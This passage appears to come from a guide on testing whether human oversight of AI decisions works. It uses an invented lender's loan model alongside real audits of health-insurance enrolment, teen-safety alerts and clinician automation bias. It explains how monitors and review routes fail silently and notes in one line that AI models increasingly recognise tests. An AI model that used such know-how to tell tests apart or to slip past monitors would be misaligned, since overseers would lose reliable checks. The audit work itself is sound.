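A "black-box" test examines only what goes into a system and what comes out. To test the lender's review rule, the assessor prepares 60 loan applications that the model should propose to refuse with a confidence below 0.80. Each of these trigger cases should reach a reviewer before a letter goes out. The assessor also prepares 60 matched cases, which are nearly identical but should be refused with a confidence of 0.80 or above, for example because the same applicant has a slightly larger debt. The procedure lets the system refuse these without review. The assessor can estimate the scores in advance by running drafts through a copy of the model. The decision log later records the live system's actual scores.

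The test also needs matched cases, which should not trigger the control, because a control that reacts to everything would pass a test that contained only trigger cases. A system that warned parents after every conversation their child had with a chatbot would never miss an emergency, but parents would soon stop reading the warnings. Matched cases also help the lender's assessor find other problems, because if reviewers open refusals that should never have entered their queue, either the routing rule is wrong or somebody has spotted the test applicants.

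All the refusals should be correct under the lender's policy, so that a careful reviewer will confirm them. These probes test whether a case reaches a person in time. The assessor needs seeded errors to find out whether that person notices a wrong proposal.

The cases should vary in anything that might affect how the system routes them. If all sixty applications went through the website on weekday mornings, the assessor would miss faults that appear only in the mobile app or at weekends. Several cases should score just below 0.80 and several just above, because a wrong threshold or a rounding error shows up only near the limit.

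For each case, the assessor records whether a person opened the file, when they did, what they decided and what the applicant received. Having the letters sent to addresses the assessor controls lets the assessor compare the postmarks with the log. If the log shows a review on Tuesday afternoon but the envelope has Monday's postmark, the review came too late. To check that an override changes the outcome, the assessor can tell one reviewer about the test and ask them to override a chosen case. The letter should then offer a loan, which the lender must cancel before any money moves.

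### Fictitious applicants for health insurance

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) has tested the federal Marketplace, where Americans buy subsidised private health insurance, in much this way. The Marketplace automatically compares applicants' details with government records and requests documents when it can't confirm them. For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), investigators invented 20 people and applied for insurance in their names. They followed the website's instructions as ordinary customers would, including instructions to make phone calls.

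The investigators submitted the first four applications in October 2024, using Social Security numbers that the government had never issued. All four applicants received fully subsidised insurance for the last two months of the year, at a cost of about $2,350 a month. For 2025, the Marketplace approved 19 of the 20 applications. The investigators dropped the other one when its broker stopped replying. The Marketplace later cancelled one policy because the applicant had not supplied proof of citizenship, but the other 18 were still active in September 2025 and cost over $10,000 a month in subsidies.

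The first four applications took two routes, and the controls failed differently on each. Two went through the website, where the applicants failed the online identity check, as the investigators had expected, but passed after sending in fictitious documents. The other two went through insurance brokers by phone. The brokers' software correctly flagged the Social Security numbers as unverified, but the applications went through after the brokers called the Marketplace's call centre, and nobody asked these applicants to prove their identity. An assessor who had tested only the website would have missed that the people who dealt with the automatic warning let the applications continue.

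The Marketplace notified one applicant that it had confirmed their income from the documents they had submitted, but the investigators had submitted none. This error would have been almost impossible to find in the Marketplace's own records, because the income check would have looked complete to anyone reading the file later. In the 2024 applications, the deadlines for supplying documents fell after the insurance had ended, so the document requirement could not have prevented the subsidy even if it had worked perfectly.

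GAO says its results can't be generalised to everyone enrolled because it didn't choose the test applicants at random. The results show that the controls can fail, but they don't measure how often. GAO also analysed the enrolment data for signs of the same weakness among real policies. It found over 29,000 Social Security numbers with more than a year's worth of subsidised coverage in 2023, including one that appeared on over 125 policies. Some of these could be typing errors, but the two methods together provide stronger evidence than either would alone. The lender's assessor can also combine them, using probes to find a weakness and the decision log to count the applicants it affected.

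The published test did not include a matched group of genuine applicants with unusual papers. A Marketplace would easily have passed by rejecting everyone whose details did not match immediately, but it would also have shut out people entitled to insurance. Officials told GAO that they deliberately allow a new enrolment under a number already in use so that victims of identity theft can still get covered. An assessor who recommends a stricter check should also test how it affects honest applicants.

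Repeating a test also shows whether anyone has fixed the weakness. GAO describes the new results as generally consistent with its results for 2014 to 2016. In a later report on the same marketplace, GAO found that the responsible agency was exploring new controls for 2027 but had not decided on any.

### Making the cases realistic

Invented applicants tend to have no past records. GAO's applicants failed the website's identity check because it asks questions based on a credit report, and they had none. At the lender, an applicant unknown to the credit reference agency might be refused with confidence 0.99, so the case wouldn't test the rule for doubtful cases. The agency could set up test files to solve this. Alternatively, the assessor could use volunteers who apply under their own names with their real finances, though it may be hard to find 60 with the right scores.

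The age of a test account can also affect the result. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested the alerts that ChatGPT can send to parents. Its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The assessor should therefore test both new and old accounts, or at least report which kind the test covered, because testing only one kind can give a wrong impression of how well the alerts work.

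Reviewers can recognise a test from its timing. The lender's six reviewers handle about 109 files a day between them, so 60 test applications on one morning would stand out. Sending three a day over four weeks would avoid this. Afterwards, the assessor can show the reviewers a mixture of real and test files and ask them to pick out the tests. If they do much better than chance, they may have recognised the cases at the time and taken more care over them. AI models also increasingly recognise tests.

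### When the company disputes the result

Outside testers often have no agreement with the company about what counts as a failure. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), a report from the American children's campaign group Fairplay, started from the 53 safety announcements Meta listed for Instagram. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 of them. Most concerned filters and settings, but the method would also work for human oversight.

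The testers set up accounts for teenagers, for supervising parents and for people trying to contact teenagers. For each tool, they wrote down when it should activate and what it should then do. They tested the teenagers' accounts just after creating them and again two weeks later, recorded the screen throughout, and repeated some trials to check whether the results were consistent. They rated 30 tools red, 9 yellow and 8 green. Meta responded that the report misrepresents its efforts on teen safety, according to Value The Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*.

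Meta has some grounds to object to the rating system. Red covers both tools that no longer existed and tools that users could get round within three minutes. A tool could be rated yellow for being off by default, even if it worked as Meta had described when turned on. The share of tools that functioned must therefore be higher than the 17% rated green. Fairplay also campaigns for legislation that Meta opposes, although Cybersecurity for Democracy endorses no legislation.

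Individual results are harder to dismiss, because one recorded counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that something can't happen. Meta had said that adults could not message teenagers who didn't follow them, but in March 2025 the testers did so from an adult account to a teenager's. The report says Meta appears to have fixed the fault since, which is another reason to date every result. The report doesn't estimate how often teenagers come to harm, because test accounts can't show that.

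A follow-up study led by Laura Edelson of Northeastern University addressed the main weakness of the ratings by separating the kinds of failure. According to the Social Science Research Council, her team asked of each tool, "does it work as described, and can a child realistically use it?" Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 51 of 86 tools on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube failed. Nine were missing, 34 were broken, and 8 worked but were too hard to find or set up. The company can respond differently to each kind of failure, for example by correcting its website when a tool is missing or repairing a tool that is broken. TikTok replied that its internal review had confirmed that its features worked as intended, but its statement gave no test results to compare with Edelson's.

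The dispute over ChatGPT's alerts concerns a control much more like the lender's. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* says that software detects signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation, and the company contacts the parents if the team sees signs of acute distress. Common Sense Media's testers ran the same prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline number.

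Two alerts for 251 serious prompts don't establish a detection rate below 1%, because a message can call for a helpline number without meeting OpenAI's standard for contacting parents. Several prompts may also belong to one conversation, for which a single alert would be enough. The dozen or more new accounts that produced no alert are better evidence, because the testers discussed these subjects on them for up to an hour. If there were 13 such accounts and each should have triggered an alert, seeing none would rule out an alert rate above about 21% on accounts of that kind.

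OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. It also said that linking a teenager's account to a parent's can take several hours because it checks the adult's identity, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour after that. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for over three hours and still produced no alerts. Tech Times UK prints both statements, but neither includes the records needed to resolve the dispute.

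Those records would have to show when each account became active, whether the software flagged the conversation, and what the human reviewers decided. An outside tester cannot tell whether an alert is missing because the software overlooked the conversation, the reviewers thought it did not amount to acute distress, or they guessed that it was a test. An assessor working with the company can follow each probe through the company's logs and find the step that failed. The company also has to state its promise precisely. The one-hour commitment is much easier to test than the statement in OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* that the system "may" notify parents "in limited situations", because no single missing alert could disprove that statement.

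### Permission, secrecy and removal

GAO's investigators produced counterfeit documents, but they worked at the request of congressional committees and under the standards for federal investigators. A private assessor who did the same without permission could face a fraud charge. The lender's assessor therefore needs written authorisation from a manager with the power to give it, covering the number and type of cases, the dates and the people involved. The credit reference agency and any company that hosts part of the system should also agree, because the test cases will pass through their computers. Volunteers must consent in writing, and the assessor should warn them if the application could appear on their credit record.

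Only a few people should know the test dates: the manager who authorised the test, a lawyer, and an administrator who can pull a case out if something goes wrong. The head of lending shouldn't be among them if the test might show that the head of lending discourages careful review. Telling reviewers that test cases will appear sometime during the year is fair and does little damage to the results. Regulators have more formal secrecy rules for simulated cyberattacks on banks.

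Test cases also take reviewers' time away from real people's cases. If 51 of the lender's 60 trigger cases reach a reviewer and each takes 18 minutes, the test uses about 15 hours of the team's time, which is tolerable over four weeks. A team that reads messages from suicidal teenagers may have much less time to spare, so its assessor should send only as many cases as the test needs, preferably when extra staff are on duty.

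Afterwards, somebody has to remove the fictitious applicants. The assessor should keep a list of their application numbers outside the lender's systems and check that the lender has accounted for all 120. They could otherwise end up in several places:

- the lender's accounts, if an approved loan pays out
- the credit reference agency's files
- approval statistics that the lender sends to its supervisor
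- the data for training the next model

The last of these is easy to overlook. Applications designed to fall just above or below 0.80 are not typical, and a model trained on them could learn patterns that don't hold for real customers. The assessor should keep a separate copy of the logs and letters, because deleting the cases from the live system would otherwise destroy the evidence too.

### Nine refusals without review

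At the lender, the system refused 9 of the 60 trigger cases without review. These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Confidence of the proposed refusal | Trigger cases | Reviewed before the letter left | Refused without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 51 | 51 | 0 |
| From 0.70 up to 0.80 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 60 | 51 | 9 |

Nine of the 60 probes skipped review, which is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 27%. The interval would be a fair estimate of the share of all doubtful refusals that skip review only if the probes resembled the lender's real applications. In the records, the share was 20% (6,000 of 30,000), which is within the interval. But if the assessor had put 30 of the 60 probes between 0.70 and 0.80, half of the 60 would probably have skipped review, even with no change at the lender.

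The pattern of failures is more useful than the percentage. If the nine failures had been randomly distributed among the 60 cases, the chance of their being exactly the nine in that range would be less than one in ten billion. Overworked reviewers would have missed cases at all levels of confidence. A clean break at 0.70 points to a software setting, and the configuration review had already found a live threshold of 0.70. The probes also show that the setting affected letters to applicants as expected.

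All 51 cases with a confidence below 0.70 reached a reviewer, which rules out a failure rate above about 5.7% for similar cases. Once the lender has restored the threshold, the assessor should send new applications in the affected range, because the staff who handled the repair will know the old ones.

### Causing technical faults

Probes test the system under ordinary conditions, but oversight often has to work when a connection is down or half the team is ill. Buscemi and colleagues include "chaos engineering", the practice of causing controlled faults in an environment that resembles the live system, in their list of checks under the AI Act. They ask the assessor to determine whether the company has carried out such tests, and they list stress testing with extreme loads as a separate check. If the company's own tests give convincing results, the assessor may only need to repeat a few.

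Five faults would cover most of the technical parts that the lender's reviewers depend on.

| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost data feed | Cut the connection to the credit reference agency for an hour | The system holds every application that needs the missing data |
| Undelivered alert | Address one malfunction alert to a mailbox that rejects it | The software reports the failure and alerts a second person |
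| Absent reviewer | Take two of the six reviewers off the rota | A manager reassigns their files, and no letter leaves unreviewed |
| Full queue | Load more files than the team can review in two days | The files wait, and a manager receives a warning |
| Monitor offline | Stop the data that feeds the monitoring screen | An alarm reports that the monitor has stopped |

The lender's written procedure doesn't cover any of these responses, so its managers have to commit to them before the test. Otherwise, they could describe whatever happens as the intended behaviour.

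To test a lost feed, the assessor runs a fixed set of applications with the connection working, then runs the same set without it. If the system stops, that is inconvenient but safe. It is worse if the system treats an empty answer from the agency as "no debts" and approves people who can't repay, or refuses applicants with high confidence because their history is blank. The high confidence would also keep those refusals from reaching the reviewers, so the fault would disable the safeguard just when the lender needed it. Partial losses are also worth testing, such as a feed that returns last month's data, because the software may be unable to detect them. Starling's sanctions screening had a similar problem.

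An alert can be delivered without anyone acting on it, as happened with Knight Capital's 97 unread emails. The assessor should therefore measure the time until a person responds, not just the time until delivery. To test the lender's 24-hour rule, the assessor should submit a test report of a suspected malfunction through the form that reviewers use, and can then follow it to the senior panel.

The assessor has to calculate how long to run the absence test, because a short one would find nothing. With the threshold back at 0.80, about 136 files a day enter the queue. Four reviewers who each complete 23 files a day get through 92, so the backlog grows by about 44 a day. After just over four days it reaches 184 files, which is two days' work for four people. Suppose the software sends the proposed letter after a time-out of two working days. If reviewers take the files in order, it would send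 the first unreviewed refusals on the seventh working day. An assessor who took two people off the rota for three days would see only a growing queue. The assessor can get an answer within an hour by shortening the time-out on a test copy, but then has to check the real value separately.

A monitor that has failed can look the same as one with nothing to report, as with the disabled filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The usual remedy is to have the monitor send a regular signal while it is working, and to raise an alarm if the signal stops. The assessor tests this by interrupting the monitor and timing how long it takes for someone to notice. If the test has to run on the live system, a second monitor should run during the interruption, with its output visible to the assessor but not to the staff.

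Some of these faults will already have happened without a test. The credit reference agency has probably had an outage during the year, and two reviewers have probably been ill in the same week. The assessor should look for records from those days before causing any faults, because they show how the lender responded and checking them poses no risk to applicants. They are less clear than the results of a planned test because several things may have gone wrong at once.

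### Testing the stop function

The lender claims that the last automated decision comes within 15 minutes of the duty manager's order to stop. Most of the delay may come before the manager presses the button, so a better test starts earlier, with a message from the senior panel confirming a malfunction, sent at a time the manager doesn't know in advance. The assessor records when the manager reads the message, gives the order and receives confirmation, and when the system sends its last decision.

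If the manager is in a meeting and takes 40 minutes to see the message, and the system stops five minutes later, the lender has still met its 15-minute limit. But at 78 applications an hour, almost 60 people will have received a decision from a system that the panel knew was faulty. If the lender intended to protect those people, its claim should also have covered the time before the manager saw the message.

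The assessor should count the decisions that reach applicants after the order to stop, rather than rely on the software's report that it has stopped. Scoring may end at once while a printing firm keeps posting letters from a batch it received that morning. A server may also keep running if the order doesn't reach it, just as Knight's software installation missed one server.

The assessor next checks the state the system is in after it stops. Article 14 requires that the system can be halted in a safe state, which for the lender means that open applications wait for staff. The assessor picks several applications that were in progress and checks that none has disappeared, gone out with a default decision or lost its documents. What counts as a safe state depends on what the system does. Applicants can usually wait a day for a loan decision, but stopping an alert system leaves teenagers without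 protection, so people or a second system must take over immediately.

Restarting is a separate risk, and hurried repairs can make matters worse, as Knight's staff found. The assessor checks who may order the restart and whether they must confirm that the cause is gone. The system should restart with its approved settings, including the 0.80 threshold, and handle each waiting application once. A two-hour stop leaves about 156 applications waiting, and roughly 39 of them would go to the reviewers together when the system resumes. If the reviewers hurry to clear them, the review will be weaker.

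One successful stop is weak evidence that the stop works reliably. Even three in a row rule out only failure rates above about 63%. The assessor can get more evidence by repeating the technical part of the test 20 or 30 times on a copy of the system, then testing the human part at least once on each shift, because the duty manager at night may have less practice and nobody nearby to ask.

### Test copies and live systems

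A test copy lets the assessor cause severe faults, repeat them and stop at any time without affecting applicants. But the copy may differ from the live system in a way that changes the test result. If the lender's IT department had built a copy from the approved settings, the copy would have used a threshold of 0.80, and all 60 trigger cases would have reached the queue. The assessor would have passed a control that was failing every day on the live system. Testing on a copy also leaves out live working conditions, such as tired reviewers, a real backlog or a duty manager who is in a meeting.

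It therefore makes sense for assessors to compare the copy's settings with the live ones, begin testing on the copy, and use the live system only for what they can't test there. Probes usually belong on the live system because they do little harm. Faults such as a full queue or a corrupted data feed belong on the copy. Assessors need to test the stop function on both, because a test on the copy can show that the software halts but not that the person on shift will halt it.

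Real applicants have not consented to a live test, so the assessor and the lender should agree beforehand on how many of them it may affect and how badly. A half-hour stop delays about 39 applications at the average rate, and fewer during a quiet hour. If a fault could change decisions, the lender can hold all letters from the test period until somebody has checked them, which makes almost any mistake reversible. If a fault could cause irreversible harm, as in a hospital, the assessor should test only on the copy.

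Every live test needs one person with the authority to abort it without consulting anyone. That person should not be the duty manager whose response the assessor is timing. The conditions for aborting should be specific, such as a letter going out during a fault or more than 50 applications waiting. The team should also rehearse the recovery on the copy, because restoring a connection or setting can take longer than disrupting it. If the lender can't explain how it would undo a fault, the assessor should not cause it in the live system and should report the missing recovery plan as a finding.

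## Testing reviewers with deliberate errors

The hypothetical lender's probes showed which doubtful refusals reach a reviewer, but all of those refusals were correct. The assessor can test whether the six reviewers notice wrong refusals by seeding errors among their cases and counting how many they catch.

Waiting for the model's own mistakes would take much longer because they are fairly rare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists worked with an AI system that displayed a wrong prediction in only 120 of 5,264 observations. Twelve observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the system's error. That is 0.2% of all observations and 10% of those with a wrong prediction (95% interval about 5% to 17%). At the lender, about 4% of the model's proposals are wrong, so an expert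 would have to re-decide about 1,000 files to find 40 natural errors, which would take 300 hours at 18 minutes a file.

### Choosing the errors

Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes the model makes. The lender's assessor found eight such mistakes through re-performance and will find more in complaints that the lender upheld. These mistakes might include a misread payslip, a debt counted twice or another person's credit record attached to the file. An expert adds one such error to each of 40 files that deserved approval, so that the model's proposed refusal is wrong. A second expert confirms that the lender's policy called for approval.

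If the deliberate errors are too obvious, reviewers will seem better at catching errors than they are. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an AI assistant that cites medical sources for its answers. Forty-six physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer. Overall, the assistant raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

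In 48 of the 736 decisions, however, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong. Physicians who thought that no citation supported the wrong answer kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). Those who thought that at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23 (34.8%). The physicians rated the citations themselves, and one who already believed the assistant might have rated its sources generously, so Chanda and colleagues can't establish that the citations changed the physicians' minds. But the gap is so large that a test without persuasive errors would probably overstate the detection rate. The lender's assessor should therefore include some refusals with a convincing but wrong explanation, such as one that quotes a real payslip from a month when the applicant was on unpaid leave.

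The assessor can also check whether reviewers catch invented errors more often than the model's own. Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the model's own errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. A ratio above 1 means the checker tends to overlook the kinds of mistakes the model makes. Suppose half of the 40 errors came from the model and half from the assessor, and reviewers missed 8 of the first group but only 2 of the second. The ratio would be 4, and the combined detection rate of 75% would overstate how often reviewers catch the model's own errors. Twenty errors of each kind is a small sample, though, and a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in 15.

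### Mixing errors with correct files

The lender's test has 240 files, 40 with errors and 200 without. Each reviewer gets 40 files, which take about 12 hours to review. The correct files, like the matched cases among the probes, show whether reviewers can tell files with errors from files without them.

About 17% of the test files contain errors, compared with about 4% in ordinary work. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, partly because they become quicker to conclude that nothing is there, so reviewers may catch a larger share of errors in the test than in ordinary work. A test at the 4% rate would need 1,000 files and 300 hours of the reviewers' time, so most assessors will have to accept a higher rate and report it.

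Published experiments often use even higher error rates. In the mammogram experiment covered by *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 images with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of images rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones. It fell less among very experienced readers. The review cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI product did not exist. The lender's reviewers have used their model for a year, so the assessor doesn't need to build trust first.

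The errors should appear in random positions, because reviewers would soon notice if every sixth file was wrong. They should also appear throughout the day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study in which airport screeners under high workload detected fewer prohibited items after ten minutes. The hit rate dropped by 2% and then fell faster as the shift went on. Loan files take far longer to review than X-ray images, so the ten-minute figure doesn't apply to loan reviewers, but a test that ended at 10 a.m. could still miss a decline in the afternoon.

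### Blinding and scoring

In an announced test, reviewers know that some files contain errors but not which ones. Small details can give the errors away. For example, if the assessor edits only the 40 files with errors, reviewers may notice that some payslips have a newer file date. The assessor should therefore prepare all 240 files the same way. The person who scores the answers should not know which reviewer gave them.

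The screen should also present information in its usual order. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment. The lender's reviewers see the proposed refusal first every day. If the test asked for their own view first, as Chanda and colleagues did with their physicians, the reviewers would probably do better than they do in their daily work.

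Before the test, the assessor has to decide what counts as catching an error. An override should count only if the recorded reason identifies the seeded error. A reviewer might override a refusal because the letter misspells the applicant's name, without noticing that the model counted a debt twice. The assessor also has to decide how to score a file that the reviewer sends back for more documents. In an example from AESIA's guide, a system proposes the wrong insulin dose, and the doctor must mark it as wrong and enter the correct one. The lender's assessor could likewise score noticing and correcting an error separately, because a reviewer may spot a misread income and still approve too large a loan.

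### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

There are four possible results for each file. The lender's reviewers produced the following (invented) results in the announced test:

| | Reviewer overrides the refusal | Reviewer confirms the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is wrong (40) | 30 hits | 10 misses |
| Refusal is correct (200) | 20 false alarms | 180 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 87%. This is the detection rate for errors that reach a reviewer. The false alarm rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%.

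These terms come from signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study tasks such as watching a radar screen. Langer and colleagues cite earlier work that applies it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory's sensitivity index, d′ ("d prime"), measures how well someone tells wrong outputs from correct ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the lender, z(75%) is 0.674 and z(10%) is −1.282, so d′ is 0.674 + 1.282, or about 1.96. The 95% interval is roughly 1.5 to 2.4.

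The formula assumes that each file gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong the refusal is. Wrong refusals usually look worse than correct ones, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, d′ is the distance between the two peaks. The reviewer overrides the refusal when the impression passes a personal threshold. Lowering that threshold produces more hits and more false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

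| Reviewer | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's team | 75% | 10% | 1.96 |
| Someone equally perceptive but readier to override | 90% | 25% | 1.96 |
| Someone who overrides three files in four at random | 75% | 75% | 0 |

An assessor who looked only at hit rates would rank the last reviewer equal to the lender's team. But an assessor can't judge from d′ alone whether the oversight is good enough, because the first two reviewers have the same d′ and make different mistakes. The second reviewer lets through fewer wrongful refusals but approves more loans that the policy forbids, and the lender has to decide which mistake is worse.

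False alarms also matter more in ordinary work, where most refusals are correct. If the reviewers handled all 24,000 logged files as they did the test files, they would catch 720 of about 960 wrongful refusals but also overturn about 2,300 correct ones. Roughly three in four overrides would therefore be mistakes.

The result narrowly meets the test plan's 75% mark. The assessor would have needed at least 35 hits out of 40 to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 75%. The plan should therefore have specified whether the mark applied to the observed rate or to the lower end of the confidence interval.

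### Why the daily records look so much worse

The lender's records suggest that reviewers catch at most about 10% of wrongful refusals, even after allowing for mistakes in the re-performance. If the reviewers had worked every day as they did in the test, they would have made about 3,000 overrides in the year, but they made 48.

There are several plausible reasons for the difference:

- The reviewers knew about the test and read more carefully.
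- Errors were about four times as common in the test.
- The seeded errors may have been easier than the model's own.
- Overriding had no consequences, since the test loans weren't real and no manager would ask about them.

The last reason concerns reviewers' willingness to override, not their ability, and the assessor can look for evidence of it by having an expert re-decide the 48 overrides. If reviewers notice as much in daily work as they did in the test but are extremely reluctant to override, roughly 45 of the 48 should be right, because they would act only in blatant cases. If they give a few files their full attention and confirm the rest unread, only about 11 should be right. If they override without regard to the file's contents, about 2 should be. These are rough estimates from the bell-curve model, so a result of 35 would be hard to interpret, but the assessor could easily tell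 45 from 2. If reviewers are reluctant to override, the lender would need to change how managers treat disagreement. If they are confirming files unread, it would need to find out why.

Pistillo and colleagues also expect these tests to overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. A poor result is therefore strong evidence against a control, while a good one shows mainly that reviewers can catch errors when they are looking for them. The lender's 75% doesn't invalidate the finding from its records, but it suggests that retraining the reviewers to recognise errors won't solve most of the problem.

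### Training and warnings offer limited protection

A company might respond that its reviewers have had AI training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got unmodified recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

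Physicians given the unmodified recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given the flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the unmodified group and 76.1% in the flawed group. These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the whole difference came from those three, the drop on them was about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of the flawed advice probably went unread.

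The trial shows that trained physicians can still follow bad advice. It had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training helps. It also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

Experience with a faulty system may not be enough either. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers report an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after having the algorithm explained to them and using it for several rounds. They cite this result to argue that the law should require tests of human oversight.

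Discrimination is harder to test with seeded errors, because each refusal may be defensible on its own. The fairness experiment that EU Policy Lab summarised shows the difficulty. The full study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, recruited 1,411 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a loan or a job. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

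One group of 460 professionals decided alone. Another 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. Participants followed the generic system as often as the fair one, despite a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Professionals who decided alone tended to prefer women, those with the fair system showed no such preference, and those with the generic system discriminated against women.

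Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. People can ignore much of a system's advice and still be influenced by its bias, so frequent disagreement with the AI doesn't show that reviewers are correcting discrimination.

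To test for this, the lender's assessor could prepare two versions of the same borderline file that differ only in the applicant's gender or nationality. Different reviewers would get each version, and the assessor would compare how often they overrode the refusal in each. Reliably detecting a difference between override rates of 10% and 20% would take about 200 files of each version, or 120 hours of review.

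### Test environments and live work

AESIA's December 2025 guide describes one way to run such a test, a "forced error" mode that the provider builds for test environments only. The provider explains the mode in the manuals. The deployer uses it with data and cases like those in real use, both before the system goes live and when training staff.

This arrangement is safe and fairly cheap, and even a small deployer could use it. But the provider chooses the errors and has an interest in choosing easy ones, so an assessor should add some of their own. Reviewers in a test environment also know that nothing depends on their answers. The test can show which errors they are able to notice, but not whether they still pay attention during routine work months later.

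Airports test security screeners with deliberate errors during live work. In threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about industrial inspectors and people who monitor radar. Pistillo and colleagues cite the method as one that American regulators already require, and the UK regulates its use for cabin baggage.

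Besides measuring performance, the inserted threats give screeners more reason to keep looking, because threats are less rare, and feedback they almost never get from real bombs. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* lists better motivation and vigilance among the benefits, though QinetiQ supplies the images and has an interest in the programme. The measurements are clearly useful, since images inserted during real work revealed the decline over a shift that CASRA describes.

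Test errors can be unrealistic even in live testing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, note that some inserted images look artificial, which could undermine the method. A screener might learn to spot the editing instead of the bomb. To check for this, the US aviation regulator's *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed comparing screeners' hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections on real and fictional threats. If screeners find the fictional threats much easier to detect, their scores will overstate how well they detect real ones. The lender's assessor can likewise compare how well reviewers catch seeded errors and the model's own errors.

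The most important difference between the airport and insulin pump cases is the harm a missed test error can cause. No weapon gets on the plane if a screener overlooks a fictional gun, but a doctor who overlooks a deliberately wrong insulin dose could poison a patient. AESIA's restriction therefore makes sense for insulin pumps, but it is probably too strict for systems where an assessor can prevent a missed error from causing harm.

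The lender is one of these, as long as the assessor uses fictitious applicants and never alters a real person's file. If a reviewer misses the error, the refusal letter goes to the assessor, as with the probes. One error per reviewer per week would produce 40 errors in about seven weeks and raise the share of wrong refusals in the queue only from about 4% to 5%. The announced test should still come first, because it can expose a reviewer who doesn't know how to read a payslip before anyone measures attention. A live detection rate close to 10% would then confirm the finding from the records. A rate close to 75% would suggest that the seeded errors are easier to spot than the model's own, or that the reviewers have learned to recognise them.

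### Scores and debriefing in a small team

With 40 errors split among six reviewers, the test can produce a result for the team but can't rank its members, because each reviewer sees only six or seven errors. If one catches 5 out of 7, the 95% confidence interval for that person's detection rate runs from about 29% to 96%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining enough data before judging an airport screener, and using a large, representative set of threats. It also warns that scores depend on image difficulty, including how cluttered the bag is. Similarly, a loan reviewer who happened to get the hardest files could look careless.

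The assessor should still look at individual results, because the team's average can hide a serious problem. For example, one reviewer could have missed all 7 of their errors while the other five caught 30 of 33. If that reviewer's true detection rate were 75%, the chance of missing all 7 would be less than one in 10,000. For a reviewer with a perfect score, z(100%) is infinite, so a common fix is to add half a hit and half a miss, which turns 7 out of 7 into 7.5 out of 8.

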